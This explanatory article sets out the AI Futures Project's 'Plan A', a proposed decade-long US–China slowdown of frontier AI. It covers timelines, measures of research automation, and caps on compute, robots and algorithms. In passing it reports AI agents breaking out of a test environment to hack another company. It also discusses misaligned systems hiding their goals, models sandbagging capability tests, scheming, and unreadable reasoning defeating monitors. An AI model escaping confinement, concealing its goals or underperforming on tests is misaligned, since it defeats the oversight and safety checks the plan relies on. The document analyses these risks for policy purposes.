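# How a ten-year, US–China-led slowdown of AI would work once AI automates AI research

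## What is proposed, and why slow down when AI automates AI research?

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to slow the development of the most capable AI systems for about ten years. The agreement would begin when AI systems are about to do most AI research themselves, and later expand to every country with a major AI programme or a role in the AI chip supply chain. Its central rule forbids developers to let AI systems improve their own successors at full speed. Companies would still sell AI services, build data centres and train better models, but the models could not exceed a capability ceiling that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning systems that match or beat the best human experts without being superintelligent. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at essentially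 all cognitive tasks, would follow around 2040 if researchers had by then learned to make it safe.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed the plan in *AI 2040*, a book-length scenario published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, explained it at length in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects life under the slowdown would still change faster than at any time in history, with economic output perhaps doubling every year.

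### Models, training and the intelligence explosion

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training creates or changes the weights by running the model on large amounts of data or practice tasks and adjusting the numbers so that the outputs improve. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a customer's question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips, and nearly all the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres. Plan A would require developers to publish what they do in training but would keep customers' conversations private.

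Alignment means giving an AI system the goals and behavior its developers intend. Control is the more modest aim of confining and watching a system so closely that it can do little harm even if its goals are wrong. Plan A relies on control for the middle years and on alignment for the end.

Developers already use AI systems to write much of their code. AI research automation is the point at which AI systems do most of the work of designing and training better ones, including proposing ideas, running experiments, reading the results and fixing the code. The better systems then do the next round of research. Kokotajlo calls this loop recursive self-improvement in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, and he grants that nobody knows how much it would speed up research. If the speedup is very large, the result is an intelligence explosion. Will MacAskill and a colleague argued in *Preparing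 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with many hard-to-undo decisions in quick succession.

### The case for slowing at this point

The argument starts from a forecast that AI research automation is close. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation is the end of 2028. He relies partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a coding task an AI agent can finish alone, counted in the time a human would need. That length has grown exponentially for years. He also points to revenue. Automating the whole economy would be worth something like $40 trillion a year, and a company would first be able to do it while earning far less. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year, and at that rate it would reach the range where a company might have this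 ability in the early 2030s. The evidence is indirect, because coding is only part of research, the newest models have outgrown METR's tasks, and revenue measures what customers will pay for. Kokotajlo thinks the best objection is that current systems need far more examples than a person does to learn a new task. He replies that AI research generates plenty of examples, and that it is fairly easy to tell which experiments worked.

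What happens after automation is harder to test in advance. The AI Futures Project guesses that superintelligence would follow within a few months to a year, though Kokotajlo is quite uncertain about this. The guess comes from modelling, because no one has yet observed a fully automated research programme.

The argument for slowing down also concerns oversight. Kokotajlo's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked why developers could not just fix each fault as it appeared. In a recent example, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that this approach works only for faults that developers can see. A capable system that understands its situation and has the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer needs to. He added that developers will probably change methods several times on the way to superintelligence,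 with many training runs for each method, and may have to stop and start again more than once. Safer designs may also carry a "safety tax", meaning that they need extra compute, money or time.

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that present safeguards fail in practice, but it does not show how long alignment would take. For that, Kokotajlo relies on his own judgement that hard problems usually take more than three months and that this one will probably take more than a year. He is not sure ten years would be enough, and thinks it probably would not be if humans did all the research.

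That last doubt is the main reason for not stopping at today's level. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, cooperating honestly and running at a hundred times human speed, would solve alignment in a few years. Much depends on whether the AIs are honest. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a critique of companies' safety plans, explains that for such a scheme to work at Google, the company must have aligned the AI that does the alignment research, be able to spot its misalignment easily enough, or have some way to get sound work from it even if it is misaligned.

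Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, worked out the timing in more detail in a supplement, which another writer summarized in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. They propose that a responsible company pause at the lowest level of general ability at which AI systems, if aligned, could take over both AI research and continuing safety research. A later pause yields more safety work per month, and the systems studied during it more closely resemble the dangerous ones. The argument for waiting holds only if the danger before that level stays fairly low, an assumption the summary's writer had to supply.

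However, Greenblatt and Larsen were advising a company with a lead of one to twelve months, which has to use that time where it helps most. A ten-year agreement removes most of that scarcity, and their own roadmap allows a developer with a large lead to pause earlier and still have enough time left at the higher level. The usefulness of AIs as researchers is therefore a reason to let the ceiling rise during the agreement, but a much weaker reason to delay the agreement until automation is close.

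The start date rests more on political forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes a government that acts only after a series of alarming episodes convinces it that events are out of control. In the scenario, AI becomes the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election because its effects on companies and jobs have become hard to ignore. Kokotajlo has already revised part of this forecast. He told Lawfare that he regrets a plot in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, and that serious domestic regulation should probably come first. He was also encouraged by a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development, which about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed after the scenario came out. He said OpenAI and Anthropic both called it reasonable. If there can be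 enough political will to act before AI automates AI research, the argument gives governments little reason to wait.

Some readers would stop sooner. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them proposed an immediate halt to work on general capabilities, with exceptions for narrow uses such as drug development. Society would then spend 50 to 100 years absorbing the AI of 2026. This reader thought it reckless to keep advancing AI to just below the level at which humans lose control. Another doubted that control still works now, and placed the point of no return at the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. A defender of the plan replied that if control fails below top-expert level, the pause must come at whatever lower level humans can control. The two sides can agree on that rule, but they differ over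 where the level lies, which is an empirical question that nobody has yet measured, and over how wide a margin to leave beneath it, which is a judgement about acceptable risk.

### Plans A to D

Before *AI 2040*, Greenblatt used the lettered plans in an October 2025 post, "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk", where Plan A named a category. In *AI 2040*, Plan A is one particular agreement. The scenario presents the plans as choices facing an American president at the end of the decade, and Kokotajlo orders them by how much each would slow AI down.

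| Plan | What the US government is willing to do | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| D | Let the companies race through the intelligence explosion | None |
| C | Regulate its own companies, but only as far as the lead over China allows | A few months |
| B | Regulate as in Plan C, and also slow China against its will, through strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes | Somewhat more than Plan C |
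| A | Make a deal with China that each country can verify | About ten years |

Beyond these lies Plan S, which would shut down frontier AI development for decades.

The table shows why the sources treat a deal as different in kind from domestic regulation. Kokotajlo estimates that the US leads China by about six months. A government that refuses to fall behind can delay for safety by at most that long, however worried it is. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even with a responsible company leading. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, uses a similar timescale and describes a coordinated pause of more than four months as long.

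In the scenario's short versions of Plans B, C and D, the two countries negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. The political will that Plan A needs is therefore partly a willingness to be inspected, which fear of AI does not automatically produce. The list of plans also omits the option of one country slowing down alone and hoping that its rival follows. Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards this option, in which the United States would adopt rules first and then invite China to match them.

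Ten years is a compromise. Alexander argues that arms control agreements tend to decay, that hidden chips would in time let a cheating country catch up, and that better hardware and algorithms would eventually make dangerous training possible for small laboratories. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

### *AI 2040* and its four principles

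Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo signed *AI 2040*. It follows *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the AI Futures Project widely known in 2025. *AI 2027* was a forecast, giving its authors' best guess at each stage about what would happen next. In it, companies automate AI research in 2027, an intelligence explosion follows, and the story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

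*AI 2040* is a recommendation. It assumes that the American government follows its advice, then tries to work out how everyone else would respond. According to Alexander, the scenario has China and other countries behave believably, including by trying to thwart the United States when that would benefit them. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in the scenario in 2030, which is Larsen's median estimate and later than Kokotajlo expects. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group behind the scenario believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

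Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". Writing down, year by year, what carrying out a plan would involve exposes its gaps, and many ambitious plans fail this test. A detailed story can show that a plan is coherent, but not that it would work, because the writers choose how each difficulty turns out.

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles:

- Buy time: the parties forbid intelligence explosions, so that AI improves every year at a more ordinary pace.
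- Publish research: developers disclose how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres.
- Spread AI widely: companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, so that no company or government holds a monopoly.
- Keep progress reversible: if the agreement breaks down, the data centres built under it are destroyed, and the parties return roughly to where they began.

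These parts of the plan depend on one another. Slower progress and open research let other countries catch up, so Kokotajlo expects AI to spread without a separate programme. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a largely favourable outside assessment, treats publication as the main way the parties would decide what to regulate. Reversibility addresses a danger that the rest of the plan creates. Compute would keep growing throughout the slowdown, so if the agreement failed, the countries would resume racing with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped.

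## When would the slowdown begin, and what would happen each year?

In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, and superintelligence follows in 2040. These years are guesses. The plan moves from one stage to the next when certain conditions are met, and some of them could take much longer to meet than the scenario allows. Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on the scenario while it was being written, wanted the dates removed because he expected readers to focus on 2040 and miss the details. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), replied that a story of this kind needs dates and that critics would have mocked it without them.

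| Years | Stage | What must be true before it starts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Agreement, and a halt to all new training | Both governments want a deal and accept inspection | Each side has found nearly all of the other's chips and can monitor training |
| 2030–2035 | Controlled scaling | Monitoring works and developers publish their research | AI matches the top experts in every field |
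| 2035–2040 | Pause at top-expert-dominating AI | Developers can confine and watch systems at this level | Researchers have good reason to trust the AIs |
| From 2040 | Careful scaling to superintelligence | Researchers have an alignment method that should still work for superintelligence | No fixed end |

### From 2027 to the end of the training halt

Little changes before the agreement. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarized the scenario's yearly chapters for a Japanese consultancy, partly using AI, so his figures are second-hand. In his account, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that makes no fundamental difference, and by 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in both years software engineers still have jobs, mostly managing AI agents that cannot yet manage themselves. He expects real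 events to move somewhat faster than this.

In 2029 the US president proposes a deal and China accepts. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, but companies can keep running their existing models. Each country installs devices in the other's data centres to check that they aren't being used for training. In Hamamoto's account, by the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute, and most of the world has joined the agreement.

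A complete halt is crude but the easiest rule to check, because an inspector needs much less information to confirm that no training is happening than to confirm that a particular training run stays below a capability ceiling. A summary for policymakers, added in September 2026, describes the same order: find the world's AI compute, stop training while engineers develop better verification, then resume under regulation based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

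The length of the halt therefore depends on how soon engineers can get the monitoring technology ready. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that this would take one or two years. The halt could last a few months if they begin in 2027, but it could easily run past the end of 2030 if they begin only when the leaders sign.

### Controlled scaling, and then the pause

Training restarts in 2030 under the shared capability ceiling. Kokotajlo wants AI to then progress at a pace similar to that of the last couple of decades, which is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In Hamamoto's account, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. AIs and robots do about 20% of all work that year, weighted by economic value, and about 85% by 2035.

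In 2035, AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field, and the parties stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. They keep using the systems they have, largely for alignment research. Over the next few years, safety arguments based on control start to reach their limits. The chapters for 2038 and 2039 are titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" and "Beginning to Trust AIs".

The slowdown lasts from 2029 to 2040, and the pause is roughly its second half, when capabilities stop rising. Summaries of the plan often conflate the two. Semafor described the proposal as "a temporary pause of frontier AI research", which omits the five years in which companies train steadily better models. Even Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that the parties spend "the next ~10 years" after the mid-2030s pause on alignment, yet he puts the end of that work around 2040, which leaves about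 five years. Kokotajlo says the plan is a pause in some sense and very much not one in another.

The "ten years" is also approximate. The AI Futures Project counts from 2030, but Hamamoto reports that superintelligence arrives in early 2031 in the version of the scenario where companies race, so the delay is nine or ten years. In his supplement to the scenario, which compares the plans, Eli Lifland estimates that under Plan A about six years would pass between the first AI that can automate coding and the first that could take over from humans. His estimate is a median over good and bad ways of carrying out the plan, and it measures a different interval, but it suggests that a delay of a full decade would require things to go well.

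The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040. Alexander says the scenario places two separate decisions close together only to keep the story moving. One is to give expert-level AIs, once governments are very sure of them, the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make policy. The other is to let the AIs build superintelligence, which needs a stronger alignment method. He says humans should wait until 2100 if the AIs report that they need that long to be certain.

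This patience makes sense after the handover, because by then an aligned AI would stop humans from breaking the agreement in the most dangerous ways. Waiting is riskier before the handover. In a reply under Mowshowitz's review, someone from the project's side estimated a chance of about 50% that the deal collapses or seriously degrades before 2040. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2029, that is a risk of about 6% a year, though the real risk would be higher around wars and elections. At the average rate, a deal that lasted until 2040 would face a further risk of more than 25% if the pause were extended to 2045.

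Mitchell Porter, a commenter in the same discussion, doubts that the pause could last even five years. He argues that a world with millions of AIs working at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. He was asked in reply who would build it, since the agreement opens all legal AI research to inspection and leaves any secret project with about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Porter answered that a million such minds would not stay within any political order, however heavily they were regulated. The disagreement is about whether these AIs could be controlled. If Porter is right, the ceiling should stop at a lower level, and the pause would start several years earlier.

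### When will AI automate AI research?

In the scenario, the slowdown starts because a new president decides to seek a deal, not because of any measurement. The deal comes in time because the scenario uses Larsen's median forecast that AI would fully automate AI research in 2030, which is a year after the deal.

Kokotajlo expects it sooner, and he repeated his end-of-2028 estimate to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. His forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When he and his colleagues finished *AI 2027*, his median for human-level AI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Later he estimated that the "automated coder", an AI that can take over the programming part of research, would arrive in late 2029. The AI Futures Project moved that estimate earlier in a 2026 update, and by August the group estimated that real progress was 70 to 90% as fast as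 in *AI 2027*.

If Kokotajlo is right, an agreement signed in 2029 has about an even chance of coming after AI research is automated. In that case, it could still come before superintelligence, but negotiators would be working during the event the deal is meant to prevent.

Other forecasts are spread widely around his. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. It also cites a simple forecasting model from METR in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The company leaders know things that outsiders don't, but they also benefit from sounding close to the goal. METR's model extends current trends, which are measured mostly on tasks that are easy to score.

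### What the companies measure

Anthropic has the most direct measure, an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has the data to repeat the ratings.

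A larger problem is that the share of work AI leads is a poor guide to how fast research is going. Suppose AI did its 26% of the work instantly and humans took as long as before over the rest. Research would then take 74% of the time it used to, making it about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 50% it would be twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Real research is messier, because humans would move to the remaining tasks and AI's work takes time too. But this pattern matters for setting a threshold, because most of the acceleration comes at the very end. The index could climb steadily from 26% to 90% and then be followed by a sudden increase in speed.

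OpenAI uses a milestone. In "Research acceleration", also from September 2026, it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that humans had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A milestone is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how near the next one is, and in this case OpenAI both set the milestone and judged whether it had been met.

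A different approach is to measure the pace of AI progress itself. Anthropic has a test of this kind, based on whether the pace has doubled and stayed at that level. This comes closest to measuring what people are worried about, since automation that doesn't speed up progress wouldn't require a slowdown agreement. But the test can only confirm an acceleration well after it begins, because someone has to wait to see whether it lasts and then rule out other causes, such as a large new data centre.

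Measures of the pace of AI progress currently conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models started a new, steeper trend in capabilities on Anthropic's own benchmarks. As of August 2026, Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speedup in its benchmarks. Automation may have begun to replace human effort in AI research without yet speeding up the whole process. IFP also takes seriously the possibility that full automation would only keep progress on its present trend, because each advance is harder to find than the last or because good training data runs short.

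Tests of the separate skills that research requires are stronger evidence that automation is coming, though they are less useful for predicting when. IFP divides these skills into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. On engineering, it cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. Anthropic has also found that its models now clearly beat humans at making AI training run faster when both have the same amount of time.

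The evidence on research taste is weaker. In one Anthropic study, AI systems and two human researchers spent five to seven days proposing and testing hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The AIs improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. The result is striking, but the study had only two human participants and used a problem with a measurable score. Much of the skill in research lies in finding good problems where no score exists.

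In nearly all of these cases, a company is measuring itself. It currently has reason to report high numbers, which impress customers and investors. If high numbers brought regulation, the company would have reason to report low ones, and staff could lower the index by having a person formally approve work that the AI had in effect led. A treaty could not safely rely on these figures unless inspectors could see the records behind them.

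### Setting thresholds in advance

IFP proposes using such measures without first settling how likely an intelligence explosion is. The government and the companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers away from that activity. Some would go to serving customers and building new applications, and the rest to making automated research safer or strengthening society's defences against things like cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

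The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI systems, would draft the guidelines with advice from companies and outside testers. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs, which lines of research are less dangerous, and how a company could shift its resources and stay profitable.

A threshold is politically attractive because people who believe automation will fizzle out can agree to it, expecting that no company will reach it, while people who expect an explosion get a plan before they need it. But IFP's version is much milder than Plan A. It would allow AI to improve far faster than it does now, as long as leaps like the one Mythos made in hacking ability did not come every day. IFP has not yet set numbers for its thresholds, and crossing one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. IFP does not think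 today's level of automation justifies even that.

The thresholds also depend on information that companies might not disclose. IFP has a good list of what companies should publish, including how much compute goes to experiments designed by AIs rather than humans, how often a person reviews the AIs' work, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of those it sells. But IFP wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily, and would legally require only information about how they manage risk. A company could then stop publishing a figure that showed it was approaching a threshold.

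The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would narrow this gap. It would make developers report any internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. "Materially" would need a definition, but the duty would at least apply before a model went on sale.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 ideas for American regulation include a rule that needs no threshold. It would limit which models a company may use to automate AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Each new model would then have to wait before it could help build its successor, and the rule would constrain companies more as progress sped up. The drawback is that it would apply from the first day, whether or not any danger is near.

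### The cost of starting a year early or a year late

The scenario's racing version, as Hamamoto reports it, shows how much could happen in one year. The speeds are the authors' estimates of how fast AI software research would go compared with 2026. The last column converts each speed into how much research at the 2026 pace would fit into one month.

| Date without a deal | What AI can do | Speed of research | One month equals |
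|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | Automate coding | 5 times | 5 months |
| Mid 2030 | Outperform human AI researchers | 25 times | 2 years |
| Late 2030 | Match or beat top experts in every field | 250 times | 21 years |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times | About 830 years |

By these estimates, a government that planned to act in early 2030 but acted a year late would have nothing left to negotiate about. Even a six-month delay would make it miss the period when the systems were useful and still fairly manageable. No one has observed a speedup of this kind, and the upper figures depend heavily on the model used to produce them. If IFP's slower scenario is right, AI would make only a year of ordinary progress during a year's delay, and governments could still make the deal afterwards.

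Starting a year early has several smaller drawbacks. The training halt would last longer, because the monitoring equipment would be further from ready, and IFP thinks an agreement made today would probably need very intrusive inspections or the closure of data centres. People would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Alexander adds that every year of delay leaves the world exposed to dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The loss of ordinary AI services would be small, though. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI progress stopped entirely today, existing models would change the world over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did.

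Starting early also uses up a year of an agreement that may not last. The project estimates that the agreement has about a 6% chance of collapsing in that year. If a deal that collapses and a deal that comes too late are equally bad, starting a year earlier is worthwhile whenever the chance of an intelligence explosion in that year is above about 6%. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a much higher chance for 2029. Someone who relies on METR's 2032 estimate and Epoch's flat trend might reasonably put the chance below 6%, and would then prefer to use the year to build verification equipment.

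Starting early has a benefit that this sum leaves out: if the agreement collapsed, the racers would have less compute. If the plan's reversibility rule works, the race would resume with only the chips that existed when the agreement began. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, signing the agreement a year earlier would leave the racers with about 30% of the compute they would otherwise have.

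## What would be limited?

When training restarts in 2030, the parties keep AI below the capability ceiling. A ceiling is hard to enforce by itself, because inspectors test a model's capabilities after it is built, and a company can train a model to do badly on the tests. Plan A therefore also limits three things that drive AI progress: compute growth, algorithmic improvement, and robot production. Algorithms here are the methods that turn compute into a capable model, such as the model's design and training procedure.

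### Compute

In the scenario, the countries in the agreement may at most quadruple their production of compute and robots each year. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in very large numbers. In 2032, the American caps are 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots.

In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project put the world's total compute at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. If that total quadruples each year, it reaches 800 million at the start of 2030, 3.2 billion at the start of 2031 and 12.8 billion at the start of 2032. The cap applies to annual chip production, but the total grows at nearly the same rate because, at that pace, about three-quarters of all chips are less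 than a year old. In Hamamoto's account, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and robots, China has 20% and the rest of the world has 45%. The American share of 12.8 billion is therefore about 4.5 billion, which fits the American cap.

Other figures imply slower growth. If 5 billion is 35% of the world's compute in 2032, the total is about 14 billion. Hamamoto gives 60 billion for 2034, a little over four times as much, which is about one doubling a year. Perhaps the parties tighten the limit after 2032, or the two figures measure different things, such as chips permitted and chips installed. Kokotajlo also describes a yearly doubling, but of economic output rather than of either cap.

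The cap would let capacity grow fourfold a year, which is faster than it grows today. Epoch AI estimates that capacity now doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. At today's rate, the 200 million chips would become about 7 billion after three years.

The cap is a slowdown compared with what would otherwise happen once AI automates AI research. By then, robots might be building chip factories and more robots, so chip production could grow much faster than fourfold a year without a limit. The difference in algorithms is larger still. A model's capability depends roughly on "effective compute", computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Three years of growth at the cap would multiply computing power by 64. In the racing version of the scenario, research in late 2030 runs 250 times as fast as in 2026, so one month achieves what would take about 21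 years at the 2026 pace. If each of those years doubled the efficiency of algorithms, that month would multiply effective compute by about two million without any new chips. The real figure would surely be far smaller, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments need chips. But it would have to be more than 30,000 times smaller for a month of racing to achieve less than three years of growth at the cap.

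Using safer but less efficient algorithms would also take up part of the extra compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, describes a scenario in which companies agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. With those algorithms, 64 times as many chips would provide only 6.4 times the effective compute.

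### Robots and permits

Robots belong in an AI agreement because they determine how fast AI can change the physical world, including by building power plants, data centres and chip factories. They also affect the balance of power. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have risen about ninefold, and the United States could easily crush China. A common limit on growth reduces this danger. If both countries quadruple their robots every year, the ratio between their robot numbers stays the same as when they signed.

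The parties also confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones, which inspectors from all the countries can monitor in much the same way as the data centres. Alexander's other reason for the zones is that technology for curing cancer could help someone make a biological weapon, so outsiders need to see what the new factories and laboratories are doing.

Within each country, the government enforces the caps through permits that companies can trade, a method some governments already use to limit carbon emissions. A company that wants another robot needs a permit for it, and can buy that permit from a company that has less use for it. In 2032, companies want so many more robots than the cap allows that a permit costs about $200,000, on top of the cost of the robot itself.

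In Hamamoto's account, most of the money from compute and robot permits funds a citizen's dividend, which starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032. The figures are roughly consistent. If the cap had quadrupled that year, 60 million of the 80 million robots would be new, and their permits would bring in $12 trillion. Paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would cost roughly the same. A government earning that much from permits would have a strong reason to ask its partners for a higher cap.

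Whether the robot cap matters in the early 2030s depends on how soon robots can do factory work. In the discussion under the announcement, the proposal's defenders argued that a company close to automating all of AI research is probably also close to having robots that can build and run mines, power plants and chip factories. A participant with long experience in industrial settings disagreed, and thinks researchers underestimate how hard factory work is to automate. They said that even folding sheet metal is extremely hard for machine learning, and that new factories have to wait for permits and raw materials. They expect a big robotics company founded today to reach maturity only around 2040. If the sceptic is right, a cap that lets the number of robots quadruple each year would not restrict anyone in the early 2030s, and having it would do little harm. If the defenders are right, the cap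 would limit growth within a few years. At the capped rate, 80 million American robots in 2032 would become 320 million in 2033, nearly one for every American.

Counting robots is harder than counting chips. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, so a company gains nothing by packing the same power into fewer chips. Robots have no such unit, so a cap on their number would lead companies to build bigger and stronger ones. Governments would also argue over whether a driverless truck or an automated machine tool counts as a robot. Dividing robots between countries is awkward too, because a 35/20 split would entitle the United States to nearly twice as many as China, which has far more today. Negotiators could sensibly settle the chip limits first and leave robots for a year or two, since the early agreement depends much less on robots than on chips.

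### Why let compute grow and hold back algorithms

Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The chips are kept in huge data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can count the chips, and guards can stop people from taking them.

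An algorithm may fit in a short paper or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. One commenter compared algorithms with cryptography, whose export the American government failed to control in the 1990s. Governments also can't make researchers forget a better training method, though they can reverse an increase in compute by switching off or destroying data centres.

Plan A favours improving AI through compute rather than better methods, because a secret project with a few hidden chips gains nothing when the legal data centres grow, but can use a better method that someone else discovers. In the scenario, regulators therefore try to get most of the improvement from extra training compute. They may not succeed, and one author expects about half to still come from algorithms and data. Plan A accepts some progress in algorithms as unavoidable, because alignment research also turns up better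 ways to train models.

The main danger of this choice is that somebody discovers a much better algorithm anyway. One commenter thinks researchers will probably find a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on data centres would no longer protect anyone. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, which would make such a discovery unlikely outside the large data centres. Neither commenter offered measurements. A third pointed out that Plan A makes an unexpected breakthrough more powerful, because there would be far more chips to run it on. After three years at the cap, a method that made training ten times as efficient would have 64 times as much compute available as in 2029.

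### Restricting training methods

In the scenario, the governments let each other see all AI research, and each country has its own regulator. There is no list of forbidden algorithms at the start. When one government dislikes what a company in another country is doing, the governments discuss it and may agree to ban it.

The regulators also steer companies towards advances that are hard to copy. New model designs and better rules for adjusting the weights during training are easy to copy, since a single published paper can spread them. Other advances take more than knowledge to copy, such as a huge library of practice tasks for models, software and chips designed to work together, or a method that pays off only in very large training runs. A secret project could learn exactly how such a run worked and still lack the chips to repeat it.

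Some methods are dangerous even if nobody copies them. Today's reasoning models write out their steps, which people and other AI systems can check for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers might be more efficient, but nobody could read its reasoning. The parties could ban such models and let companies make up the lost efficiency with more compute. Alexander thinks a ban would be easier under the agreement than it is now, because developers would no longer be racing towards unreadable reasoning for fear that a rival would get there first.

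Publication is meant to slow algorithmic progress by making it harder for a company to profit from a discovery, since its competitors can use it at once. But the first company to use a new method would still have a head start, and well-funded researchers like to publish. According to a participant who discussed this with Romeo Dean on a podcast, Dean agreed that the slowing of algorithmic progress has to come mainly from regulation. Much would therefore depend on how well government agencies perform.

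### Could regulators slow algorithms by more than half?

Another participant despaired at the thought of agencies doing this and explained why with a hypothetical story. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. India's regulator, known for leniency, approves it. Some academics notice that the model also seems smarter, though the standard benchmarks don't show it, and that the paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. They write to the American agency, which has only 200 staff because it started small and can hardly more than double each year. The agency is also handling complaints about biased models and an offshore data centre that harms fish.

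By the time American officials have talked to their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic crisis, and everyone scales it up. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their developers. The agency takes another month to bring this to the president, who then has to persuade several other heads of government to give up something their companies already use.

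The storyteller concluded that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most about a factor of two, and that it would favor the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules. Good AI assistants might help the agencies, but the storyteller doubted they would fix the dysfunction. These conclusions are guesses supported by a story, though each step in the story resembles how agencies often behave.

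Halving the pace of research would be plenty if research were still running at its 2026 pace, but hopeless if AI had already sped it up as much as in the racing version of the scenario. In that version, research in mid-2030 runs 25 times as fast as in 2026, so halving it would still leave about 12 years of progress, at the 2026 pace, in each calendar year. If algorithms double in efficiency each year at the 2026 pace, they would improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year at half that pace, and fourfold annual growth in chips would account for about four-fifths of the increase in effective compute. The agreement could therefore survive slow and clumsy regulation of methods if something else prevented AI systems from speeding up research.

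### Plan A*

If governments are better at controlling machines than ideas, they could mainly limit chips. A participant in the same discussion, apparently someone who had worked on the scenario for months, calls this design "Plan A*". It keeps many of Plan A's provisions, but the parties severely restrict the supply of compute instead of building large numbers of data centres, and they let work on algorithms continue. The shortage of chips would slow that work, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The proposer thinks this restriction alone could provide 15 to 30 more years in many possible futures.

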